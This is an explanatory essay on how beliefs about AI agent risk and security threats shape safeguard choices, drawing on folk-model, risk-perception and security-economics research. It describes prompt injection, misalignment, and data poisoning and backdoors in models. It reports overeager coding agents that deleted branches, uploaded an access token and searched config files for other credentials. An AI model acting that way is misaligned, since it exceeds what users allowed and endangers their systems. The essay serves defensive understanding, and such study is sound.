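# How Practitioners' Mental Models of AI Agent Risk Shape Which Safeguards Get Deployed

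## Agents, safeguards and the beliefs that connect them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). It uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one. An agent that can query a database can often delete it too, so the people who build, run and secure agents add safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent, limit, detect or reverse harm. A team's choice of safeguards depends partly on money, time and what its tools offer, and may also depend on what its members expect an agent to do wrong. Research on how these expectations affect the choice is new and takes most of its ideas from older studies of why people ignore security advice.

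The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, applies the term to any system that uses outside tools to pursue a task for a user, including a chatbot that can run code. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to choose its own actions and carry out several in sequence. The stricter definition is more useful here because most problems come from steps that nobody specified.

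### A coding agent at work

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software and can run commands, read files and change systems. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its own coding agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent runs the project's tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, finds, reads and edits the relevant source files, and then runs the tests again. The model uses each result to choose the next step, and a longer job can take dozens of actions. The developer can interrupt at any time.

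Even this small job can lead to harm in several ways. The agent reads material its user did not write, such as code from colleagues or strangers, error output, and perhaps a web page about an obscure error message. Claude Code can also run any command the developer could run from the same terminal, so if the machine holds a key to the company's cloud account, the agent's commands can use that key.

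The agent also changes files and remote systems. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can restore the earlier version. These copies don't cover remote systems, and Anthropic warns that the tool cannot undo what a command did to a database or a deployed service. Suppose the tests fail because a database has the wrong structure, and the agent repairs the database instead of the code. How much that matters depends on whether the database was a test copy or the one that customers use.

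### Four causes of a dangerous action

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. People who run computer systems already think about threats such as outsiders logging in with stolen credentials, misconfigured servers and service outages. Some of the four causes resemble these familiar threats more closely than others.

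Ordinary engineering safeguards work best against honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may treat a shared resource as a private test copy, or mistake a colleague's branch (a parallel version of the code) for its own. Engineers have always made such errors, and the usual safeguards, such as separate test and production accounts and regular backups, work whether a person or an agent ran the command.

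Prompt injection is less like older attacks than it appears. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to divert the agent from its user's task. The outcome resembles credential theft, since an outsider ends up directing someone else's account. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site executes them. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately.

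A language model does not separate instructions from data, because both reach it as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls these systems "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* and treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. The NCSC sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed, according to the cybersecurity news outlet The Record. An engineer who thinks of prompt injection as a form of SQL injection will probably look for a patch. The NCSC advises managing the risk through design and operation, which may mean giving the agent less to do.

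An overeager agent has its user's goal right and holds valid credentials, and no attacker is present, but it goes further than the user would have approved. This behaviour has no close counterpart among the usual threats. The nearest comparison is perhaps a keen new colleague with too many permissions. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. One agent deleted branches on a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to change the structure of a production database. In an example adapted from the same log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Monitoring for intruders would find none in any of these cases. Overeagerness can also be hard to separate from honest error. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeagerness, though the agent had also misread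 its instruction.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's fourth cause is narrower: an agent that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluated every model for it before release. Someone trained in conventional security would probably compare such an agent to a disloyal employee, since it has little in common with outages and wrong settings. But the Frontier Model Forum applies "misaligned" to actions that follow from a prompt injection or from small errors that accumulate over many steps, so two engineers who both worry about misalignment may have different events in mind.

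Official advice covers both old and new threats. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced joint guidance with partners in four other countries on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The notice lists privilege escalation, a long-known problem in which a user or program gains more access than it should have, alongside emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability.

### Infrastructure and behavioural safeguards

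An infrastructure safeguard is a limit set outside the model, such as restricted permissions, an isolated environment, a second approver or a backup. A behavioural safeguard works on what the agent decides to do, through training, evaluation, or review of its actions by a person or another model. Infrastructure safeguards can still give good protection to someone who has misdiagnosed the risk, because a deletion that the agent has no permission to perform will fail whether the agent was confused, hijacked or too keen. The diagnosis matters more for behavioural safeguards. For example, training a model to ignore planted instructions helps against prompt injection but does little about a wrong guess over which database is the test copy.

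The Frontier Model Forum sorts the available measures by where they sit:

- In the model, developers train for resistance to attack and teach the model to rank its operator's instructions above text from strangers.
- In the system around it, operators decide which files the agent can reach and whether data can leave the network. Many use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Some add classifiers, models that flag suspicious input or output.
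- The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and memory, is a natural place for monitoring and logs, because every action passes through it.
- For the tools, some developers keep directories of vetted ones and let users test anything else in a sandbox first.

Training and classifiers are behavioural safeguards, while sandboxes, file limits and network rules are infrastructure. The Forum draws a similar but not identical distinction between deterministic controls, which enforce a fixed rule, and probabilistic ones, which catch an attack only some of the time. For example, a company can require a second person to sign off on any change before it reaches production, and can enforce this as strictly as a file permission, but the person who signs may be careless. An approval prompt, which asks a person to approve an agent's action before the agent takes it, is a behavioural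 safeguard because its value depends on how well that person judges the action.

In practice, companies combine the two kinds. OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex, its coding agent, on its own engineers' machines. Codex works inside a sandbox, needs approval to contact unfamiliar internet domains, and keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a second AI agent reads the plan and the recent context and can approve low-risk requests without asking the engineer.

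Infrastructure limits make agents less useful, and the loss usually falls on the person who wanted the agent. The Frontier Model Forum reports a rule that some practitioners use: no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has all three, so a stranger can email it instructions to forward the inbox. Removing any one of them closes that route, but the assistant then loses the ability to look in the inbox, read mail from new correspondents or reply, depending on which is removed.

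Safeguards also differ in how visible they are. An intangible defence is a safeguard whose success leaves little to see or measure, so people must infer its value. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why ordinary computer users reject security advice. It shows that the value of security measures is hard to infer because they guard against events that might never have happened, are secondary to whatever the person sat down to do, and work through mechanisms that few people can picture.

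Infrastructure safeguards can be intangible as easily as behavioural ones. People see the worth of a backup when they restore a lost file. An access log, which records who or what touched a system, is also infrastructure, but it stops nothing. Its benefit is a shorter investigation after an alarm, and even then OpenAI finds that traditional logs mostly record what happened, so defenders still have to work out why. Among behavioural safeguards, a developer sees every approval prompt, useful or not, but the only visible effect of better training against planted instructions is fewer incidents.

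### Mental models and folk models

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. *Reasoning about possibilities*, a paper on the psychology of reasoning, recounts his proposal that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than events happen, so that the predicted result can guide a decision. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that predicted the tides even though it looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

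A mental model here is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict what will happen and decide what to do. An engineer who thinks of a coding agent as a kind of script will expect the same request to produce the same commands, while one who thinks of it as a junior colleague will expect misunderstandings and check its work.

A folk model is a mental model that many people share and that guides their choices whether or not it is accurate. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) used the idea to explain how home users justified ignoring expert advice. In *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, Wash and Rader (2011) argue that a technically wrong model sometimes leads to good security decisions. The engineer who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague is wrong about how a language model works, but may withhold the production password because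 of that belief. Withholding it also limits what a prompt injection could do, even if the engineer has never heard of prompt injection.

### Awareness, motivation and ability

A team can lack a safeguard for reasons that have little to do with how it understands the risk. Das and colleagues name three conditions that a person must meet before adopting a security measure: awareness of the threat and of the measures against it, motivation to act, and the ability to turn that intention into a working measure. A team that runs its coding agent without a sandbox may never have considered what the agent could reach. It may know but think a sandbox is too much bother, or another department's job. Or it may want a sandbox but fail to configure one that still lets the agent do its work. An outside observer can't tell which of these reasons explains the missing sandbox.

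The conditions are all necessary, and they affect one another. The review lists mental models under awareness, next to conversations with other people, media coverage and warnings. That seems too narrow, because beliefs also shape motivation. The review's influences on motivation include whether people think security is their responsibility, whether a measure seems better than doing nothing, and whether people believe their own actions make any difference. These are beliefs about the safeguard and themselves rather than the threat. Ability includes being able to tell whether a measure worked, which is hard by definition for an intangible defence.

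Das and colleagues built their framework for end users and say that nobody has validated it empirically as a model. Lee and colleagues have since used it to structure interviews with developers of agents. Applying it to developers is reasonable but imperfect, because a home user decides alone about one laptop, whereas a developer has a manager, a deadline and a budget, and often builds on components that another team controls.

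People also adopt safeguards without meeting the first two conditions. Das and colleagues cite a survey of more than 800 people in the United States and India, in which those least inclined towards security had mostly acted because they were forced to, for example by a mandatory update or an employer's policy. Some safeguards on coding agents are similarly imposed on users. Administrators at OpenAI set sandbox requirements that individual engineers cannot override. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews most actions, so even developers who have never thought about agent risk have a safeguard running.

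A belief and a safeguard can occur together even if neither caused the other. If beliefs influence which safeguards people install, people with the same tools, budget and authority but different views of an agent should protect themselves differently, and those who change their view should change their set-up. If not, people will keep whatever their tools switch on and their employers demand, and will describe the risk in terms that fit those safeguards. Interviews that record beliefs and safeguards at one sitting can hardly distinguish these cases. Better evidence would come from people who understand a risk and leave it unaddressed, or from a product whose default changes while its users' beliefs stay the same. Beliefs could well matter most for intangible defences, where people who see no result have little else on which to base a choice.

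## Why protection that nobody sees working gets less money

Psychologists and economists began studying protection against rare losses in the 1970s. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) asked what leads people to protect themselves against severe but unlikely harm, and what makes a technology seem risky. The answers are only loosely connected. People can rate a hazard as very dangerous yet see no need for more protection against it, and they can buy or drop protection for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

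### How people rate hazards

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave 76 people (members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands) a list of 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

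Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes immediately or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much personal skill helps, how new the risk is, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

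The nine ratings overlapped so much that two underlying factors accounted for 80% of the variation. Later papers called them unknown risk, for hazards that seem new, poorly understood and slow to take effect, and dread risk, for hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the study, reports the original correlations. How risky people thought an item was had correlations of about 0.65 in size with dread and severity, but below 0.1 with newness, voluntariness and controllability. People also wanted the biggest safety improvements where they saw the most risk.

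Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported a similar pattern across a longer list of hazards. The more lay people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed the expected number of deaths per year.

The 2013 repeat, with 75 Americans recruited online, produced nearly the same ranking of items by risk and the same two factors. But perceived risk was no longer clearly linked to the wish for more safety. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.25 among people who scored benefits first and from 0.66 to 0.19 among those who scored risks first, and neither new figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet participants on average found the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable. In a model using only the two factors, items that evoked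 more dread scored higher on perceived risk, and items that seemed less well understood scored lower.

The change over time may not be real, because these are averages from small samples, each correlation is based on only 30 items, and the people in 2013 were a more varied group than the League members. Still, the later result suggests that someone who calls a threat serious may not pay to reduce it. The scales also cover hazards but not safeguards. Fischhoff and colleagues asked how dangerous driving was, but not whether people thought seat belts worked.

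### Memorable disasters and lucky escapes

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate yearly deaths from 41 causes, after giving them the true figure for one. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease actually killed roughly 15 times as many. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that availability also affected their own data. Ratings of skiing and mountain climbing had moved about a point and a half towards "catastrophic" since 1978, and two widely reported avalanches had recently killed a total of eight people.

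If people decide what to fund by how easily examples come to mind, they will tend to spend money on preventing the kinds of failures that made the news. When a safeguard prevents a failure, there is no example to remember.

Insurance is a useful example because a policy has a known price but does nothing visible until a loss occurs. In the 1970s, the economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes. The federal government heavily subsidised flood cover, but few people had bought it voluntarily. Many uninsured homeowners didn't know they could get cover or what it would cost, and knowing somebody with a policy was among the better predictors of having one. In related laboratory games, Slovic and his co-workers set the premium equal to the expected loss and found that players preferred to insure against likely small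 losses over unlikely large ones. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because a risk-averse person should worry most about a ruinous loss.

People who buy insurance often let it lapse. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) followed policies from 2001 to 2009 and found that the typical household kept its flood insurance for only two to four years, less time than most people stay in a house. Kunreuther attributes this to people treating a policy as an investment, so several years of premiums without a claim look like wasted money.

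A near miss, in which only luck prevents harm, should correct this by warning people of the risk. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this idea in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) and related work. Students and people from the space industry assessed a manager who had skipped some checks on an unmanned spacecraft because of time pressure. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the craft failed. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and participants rated the lucky manager as highly as the one whose mission had no trouble.

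In another of their experiments, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on, given a 95% chance of a severe storm and a 40% chance that the storm would wreck its wheels. Three quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those without that information. Both groups knew the odds of failure, so the rover's history had made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

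The effect of a near miss depends on how people describe it. In a 2012 study with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that a near miss made people more cautious when the description stressed how close the damage had come. People tend to be more likely to buy insurance after hearing "the tree landed a foot from the car" than after hearing "the storm missed us", though both can describe the same night.

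### How security chiefs win their budgets

News of breaches seems to influence security spending even in firms, which, unlike households, employ specialists to assess the risks. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers (CISOs), who run an organisation's security. Of these executives, 88% said their budgets had grown, and one couldn't recall a request being refused, which he attributed to "the hype". When asked why they had such support, most mentioned breaches in the news, especially a recent one at the health insurer Anthem.

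Five executives felt that senior management gave them too little support. Their firms had not had any trouble recently and saw no need to go beyond what regulators required. Moore and colleagues point out that a firm can avoid trouble without being secure. The executives' accounts fit the insurance research well, but there are only five of them. IBM sponsored the study and found most of the interviewees, so the sample may lean towards firms that already took security seriously.

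Hardly anyone in the study used return on investment to choose between projects. One healthcare CISO called the idea "a fallacy" because security is a cost of doing business and creates no income to measure. Several executives said the surest way to get money was to point to a legal or regulatory obligation. Others made the benefit visible. A government CISO looked for weaknesses in his agency's own systems and demonstrated them to senior managers. A CISO at a financial firm ran a nine-month trial of software code review and could then argue that catching flaws early was saving $1–2 million.

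Formal methods didn't always replace intuition. Many firms used a framework, a structured way of listing and ranking risks, and found it helpful for explaining their plans to the board. But one security team often skipped the top ten risks in its own framework and worked on the eleventh, because its members thought it mattered most. In response, the firm considered a simpler framework that better matched the team's judgment.

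In other cases, beliefs had little to do with funding. A US federal CISO who spotted a new threat in 2014 had to put the remedy in his purchasing plan for 2017. When private firms pushed back on a budget request, they often accepted the projects and doubted only that the security team could hire enough people for them. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States. The barriers they report include limited resources and a shortage of talent, as well as cultural resistance.

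The measurement problem remains after ten years of extra attention. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues interviewed 16 current and former American CISOs in 2023 for *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (2025). One asked, "how do you quantify something that doesn't happen?" and said he didn't pretend he could. He and several others tracked whether projects were on schedule, which doesn't show whether they were the right projects to fund. Participants had more success with boards when they pointed to a gap against a published standard than when they listed risks.

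The disruption a safeguard causes is easy to see. Some of the CISOs wanted to restrict which programs employees could run and who could administer a machine. They thought these controls were effective, but network engineers need administrator rights to diagnose faults, and complaints are immediate. One CISO gave up on the idea as "an administrative nightmare", while another compromised by granting the rights on request. These CISOs understood both the threat and the remedy, so their beliefs about risk can't explain why the control was missing.

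Directors who lack security expertise depend on the CISO to tell them what the risks are. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022), based on interviews with 15 CISOs and six other senior leaders, compares the CISO to a soothsayer. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of company boards, found that non-expert directors often ask superficial questions, or reactive ones such as "Could that happen to us?" after an incident makes the news. The reactive questions are broadly what the availability heuristic would predict, since people tend to judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples of it.

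None of these studies compared what a firm spends on visible and invisible safeguards. The claim that safeguards get less money because nobody sees them working is therefore an inference from household insurance, laboratory experiments and what executives say about persuading their boards. It is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

### What a wrong belief costs

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) set out a simple model of how much a firm should spend to protect something, such as a customer list. The model can be used to work out the effect of a mistaken belief. The potential loss, L, is the damage a breach would do multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Spending an amount z lowers that probability to S(z,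 v). Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and no finite sum lowers it to zero.

A firm that cares only about the average outcome should choose z to make this as large as possible:

net gain = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

A firm's net benefit from protection is the reduction in expected loss minus the amount it spends. The firm should stop spending when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

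One formula that fits these assumptions is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection each dollar buys. The best spend is then

z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

as long as vaL is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the best spend is zero.

Suppose L is $1,000,000, v is 0.4 and a is 0.00001 per dollar. Then vaL is 4, its square root is 2, and the best spend is $100,000. Spending that much halves the breach probability to 0.2 and cuts the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000, so the firm is $100,000 better off after paying for the protection.

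Now suppose that those figures are true but the managers believe something else. They spend what looks best to them, and the firm gets the result that the true figures imply:

| What managers believe | What they spend | True breach probability afterwards | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (v = 0.4, a = 0.00001) | $100,000 | 0.20 | $100,000 |
| The threat is half as large (v = 0.2) | $41,400 | 0.28 | $75,700 |
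| The defence is half as effective (a = 0.000005) | $82,800 | 0.22 | $98,400 |
| The threat is a quarter as large (v = 0.1) | $0 | 0.40 | $0 |
| The defence is a quarter as effective (a = 0.0000025) | $0 | 0.40 | $0 |

In this example, managers who underrate the threat by a factor of four spend nothing, and so do managers who underrate the defence by the same factor. An outsider can't tell from the budget which mistake they made, but the remedies differ, because better information about attacks won't persuade someone who thinks the product is useless. Managers who think the defence is half as good as it is still spend most of the right amount, since they believe they need more of it to get the same protection. This result depends on the formula and the numbers chosen, but it suggests that moderate scepticism about a safeguard can be harmless even though strong scepticism is harmful.

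Experience is slow to correct either mistake. Suppose a firm has spent the $100,000 and faces the same odds each year, with the threat certain to arrive. The chance of a year without a breach is 80% if the defence works and still 60% if it does nothing, so one quiet year is weak evidence that the money was well spent. If the threat was small all along, with v at 0.1, the chance of a quiet year is at least 90%. Each quiet year therefore counts slightly in favour of the manager who says that there was never much to worry about. Five quiet years are nearly twice as likely under that manager's theory as under the correct one, which is that the defence works. Homeowners who drop their flood insurance after a few dry years may be making roughly the same inference, which isn't a stupid one.

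### When spending little is sensible

The same model gives reasons to keep security budgets small. For two broad classes of breach function, Gordon and Loeb show that the best spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss and is usually well below that. In the example above it is 25%. They also show that some assets may be so exposed that protecting them costs more than it saves, in which case the firm should concentrate on moderately vulnerable ones. The 37% limit depends on the model's conditions, and researchers who later relaxed one of them found cases in which the best spend approaches 100% of the expected loss. The model also leaves out catastrophic losses, because a firm that could be ruined would care about more than the average outcome.

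CISOs often accept this reasoning. One told Ruth and colleagues in an interview that a firm scoring five out of five for security was probably spending too much and might be hindering its own business.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ordinary computer users are right to reject most security advice. He compares the time it takes to follow the advice with the time it could save. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

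Herley reached similar answers using real figures. PayPal had about 70 million active users in 2008, and he put its annual fraud losses at $8.8 million, or under 13 cents per user. At the American minimum wage, 13 cents bought about a minute of a person's time. Following password advice would therefore have to take no more than about a minute a year to be worthwhile, and banks generally refunded the victims anyway. He also complained that there is hardly any good data on how often attacks occur or how much harm they do, so the promised benefits of most advice are guesses.

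The argument is strong when a precaution takes a little time from everyone and the harm is rare and modest. It is weaker for safeguards that work without anyone's attention, such as automatic backups, and for cases where one failure could put a company out of business. The calculation is also based on current losses. Existing precautions may be reducing those losses, in which case the harm would be larger if everyone abandoned them, though nobody knows by how much.

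*Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that breaking into a system can show it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A claim such as "you are not safe unless you do this" cannot be refuted, because a firm that ignores the advice and suffers no attack may just have been lucky. Security experts can therefore add measures to the list of essentials whenever a new attack appears, but they have no comparable way to remove any. A sceptical finance director can reasonably ask what evidence would show that a safeguard was unnecessary. The director's own view that the firm can do without it is also hard to test, since the firm could go years without an incident whether that view was right or wrong.

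## What home users and machine learning engineers believed about attacks

Herley defended people who ignore security advice, arguing that following it takes more time than it saves. At about the same time, Wash found that many home users instead ignored advice because it didn't match what they thought attackers were doing. Someone who believes that hackers only target banks never considers whether a firewall is worth the trouble.

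Wash interviewed 33 people who looked after their own computers. He asked which threats they had heard of and what they did about them. In a second round, he also described hypothetical situations, such as a hacker getting into their computer, and asked how they would react. He found eight folk models in their answers. Four were of hackers and four were of viruses, a word the interviewees used for almost any harmful software.

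### Eight folk models and the advice that fits them

Wash then compared the models with a dozen standard pieces of expert advice, such as running anti-virus software, making backups and being careful with downloads. A piece of advice could look essential to someone with one model and a waste of effort to someone with another. In simplified form, the reasoning goes like this:

| Folk model | What its holders expect | Advice that makes sense to them | Advice that seems pointless |
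|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses are generically bad | Some kind of trouble, with no clear idea of what or why | Avoiding suspicious files and websites | Putting effort into anti-virus software |
| Viruses are buggy software | Crashes and lost files, caused by a program the user chose to run | Care with downloads | Anti-virus software, for anyone who is careful |
| Viruses cause mischief | Pop-ups, deleted files and other annoyances that somebody intended | Backups, avoiding shady websites | Regular scans, since an infection would be obvious |
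| Viruses support crime | Quiet theft of bank details and identities | Up-to-date anti-virus software, regular scans | Backups, since thieves copy files and leave the originals |
| Hackers are digital graffiti artists | Young show-offs who damage computers to impress friends | Backups, security software | Looking for an intruder when nothing seems wrong |
| Hackers are burglars | Criminals who search any computer they can enter for financial data | Security software, good passwords | Backups |
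| Hackers target big fish | Criminals who pick rich or important victims | Very little | Nearly everything, for an ordinary household |
| Hackers are contractors who support criminals | Skilled people who steal large customer databases for criminal clients | Very little at home | Protecting the home computer |

Backups are the clearest example of this reasoning. People who think viruses delete files value backups because they can restore what was lost. People who think viruses steal bank details can see that copying their files won't help. Both groups reason correctly from what they believe, and a campaign that only repeats "make backups" gives the second group no reason to change its mind.

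Beliefs about who attackers are also affect what signs of an attack people expect to see. Wash told Michigan Public (2011) that many people pictured hackers as mischievous teenagers seeking attention, and assumed they would notice if one broke into their computer. He said hackers were actually getting in unnoticed. People who picture hackers this way treat a computer that works normally as evidence that nobody has broken in, so they have little reason to run a scan.

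The two models at the bottom of the table lead to the least protection. They are partly accurate, since criminals do pick out wealthy targets and steal customer databases, but people who hold them wrongly conclude that nobody wants an ordinary home computer.

### Why botnets fitted none of the models

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls together, for instance to send spam or overwhelm a website with traffic. Botnets depend on ordinary home computers, and Wash thought they were hard to eliminate partly because they took advantage of gaps in the folk models.

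A botnet's operator uses harmful software to break into thousands of computers and then controls them from a distance. The operator wants their internet connections and processing power, so a machine with nothing worth stealing is still useful, which undermines the big-fish and contractor models. The software works best if the owner never notices it, so people who expect crashes, pop-ups or vandalism will see nothing wrong. People who believe in burglars or criminal viruses do expect a quiet attack, but they expect to be its victims. They may check their bank statements and find nothing missing, because the attacker is using their computer against somebody else. The models also treat viruses and hackers as separate problems, whereas a botnet involves both.

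Correcting home users' beliefs might not have been enough to make them act. Botnets mostly harm third parties, so the owner of an infected computer gains little by removing the malware, even with a perfect understanding of botnets. Wash's interviews show that the folk models gave people no reason to act, but not how many of them would have acted for a stranger's benefit once they understood.

### The same beliefs with different habits

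Kauer, Günther and colleagues repeated the study in Germany in *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2012), interviewing 17 people in a first round and nine in a second. They found close equivalents of all eight models and three new ones. Some participants thought that governments wrote viruses, some that governments employed hackers, and some that hackers were campaigners, such as the group Anonymous. Kauer and colleagues suspect that news coverage was responsible, since there had recently been a controversy over German police and spying software known as the "Staatstrojaner" (state trojan).

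Habits differed more than beliefs between the two studies. In Germany, everyone who thought of viruses as generically bad used anti-virus software, even people who had never had a virus, which Kauer and colleagues note differs from Wash's findings. The Germans who thought of viruses as buggy software all used it too, although they felt mostly immune if they were careful about what they opened. Both groups said the software made them feel more comfortable. Neither model requires anti-virus software, so something else must have led them to install it. Most participants got their knowledge from the media or from more experienced friends, who may have recommended a product.

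Other habits did follow from beliefs. Participants who held the contractor model expected criminals to steal their details from a large website rather than from their own computer. Most of them were very careful about what they told online services, and they used a different password for each site so that one theft wouldn't expose the rest. Participants who thought that organised criminals chose valuable victims felt safe and made no attempt to protect themselves against such hackers, although one of them mentioned criminals building networks of home computers, or botnets, to send spam.

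Each German participant also held more than one model. A person might think that teenagers vandalise computers for fun and that gangs rob the rich, and an interviewer can't easily tell which belief led that person not to install a firewall. The German study is small and differs from Wash's in country and year, so it can't explain the difference in anti-virus use, but it does show that the same folk model doesn't always lead to the same habit.

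### More knowledge, but not always more protection

Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, asked a large representative sample of American internet users what they believed viruses and hackers do and what steps they regularly took to protect their computers. Many people had only weak beliefs about either threat, and they were the least likely to report taking protective action.

In the survey, the least protected people had no firm view at all, whereas the more memorable cases in the interviews were people with firm but mistaken beliefs. Wash and Rader concluded that educating people about security is "not simply a more-is-better issue" and that different users need different messages. The folk models suggest why. Someone who learns, correctly, that criminals steal millions of card numbers from retailers may decide that criminals have no interest in home computers. Someone who learns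 that viruses arrive in email attachments may stop opening attachments, feel safe, and take no other precautions.

Kang, Dabbish and colleagues (2015) interviewed people about how they thought the internet worked and found no direct link between technical background and the steps people took to protect themselves.

*A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022), a later survey of 12 countries, found that people who actively looked for information about digital security were more likely to believe misconceptions about every topic in the survey except Wi-Fi. People who took protective measures were less likely to believe most of the misconceptions, and on some topics this association was the stronger of the two. Looking for information may expose people to bad advice and marketing, or confused people may be more likely to look. People with accurate beliefs may protect themselves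 more, or they may learn how a safeguard works by using it. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations. Wash and Rader's result has the same weakness. They also found that both beliefs and habits varied with demographics, which could explain part of the link between beliefs and habits.

The habits themselves are also in some doubt, because most surveys rely on what people say they do. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared survey answers with recorded behaviour for 122 people over six weeks. The answers matched the recordings for only a few behaviours, mostly involving passwords, and even those correlations were weak. If that is typical, surveys may show more about how people's beliefs relate to their image of themselves as careful users than about what is running on their computers.

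### Attacks on machine learning, as engineers saw them

Machine learning engineers might be expected to have fewer misconceptions about hackers than home users, since they build the systems that attackers would target. Before agents were common, most of those systems made predictions for tasks such as sorting images, scoring job applicants or flagging suspicious payments. Researchers had found attacks that exploit the way such models learn, and called the subject adversarial machine learning.

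- In evasion, the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it.
- In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to make the model worse. A related attack plants a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing.
- In model stealing, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy.
- In membership inference, the attacker works out from the model's answers whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data.

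Several of these attacks don't require breaking into a system. A paying customer with ordinary access could attempt evasion or model stealing, and a website that trains on its users' uploads lets anyone contribute poisoned data.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Most had a PhD and had studied machine learning formally, and about half had some education in security. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. Participants described a project they had worked on, drew its pipeline (the steps from collecting data to using the trained model) on a shared digital whiteboard, and marked where they thought an attack could happen. Finally, the interviewers described specific attacks and asked how each might work against that project.

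The drawings showed which threats participants thought of unprompted and which they could work out with help. One participant marked some threats in red at the start and added others in blue after the interviewers explained evasion, backdoors and membership inference. Another marked no threats and said his company did "not really protect the machine learning part". One in three participants didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised them.

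#### Familiar threats in place of new ones

When participants did discuss these attacks, they often shifted to ordinary computer security. One started with evasion and ended up asking whether the attacker would know "which keys we use". Another thought membership inference would require logging in to the company's computers. A third said an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison his model, although the attack could arrive in data that users uploaded.

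This is much like an engineer treating prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection. These participants all pictured an attacker who first has to get past a barrier, and people who picture attacks that way will put their effort into strengthening the barrier. Passwords and access controls are worth having, but they don't stop an authorized customer from copying the model by sending it 100,000 queries.

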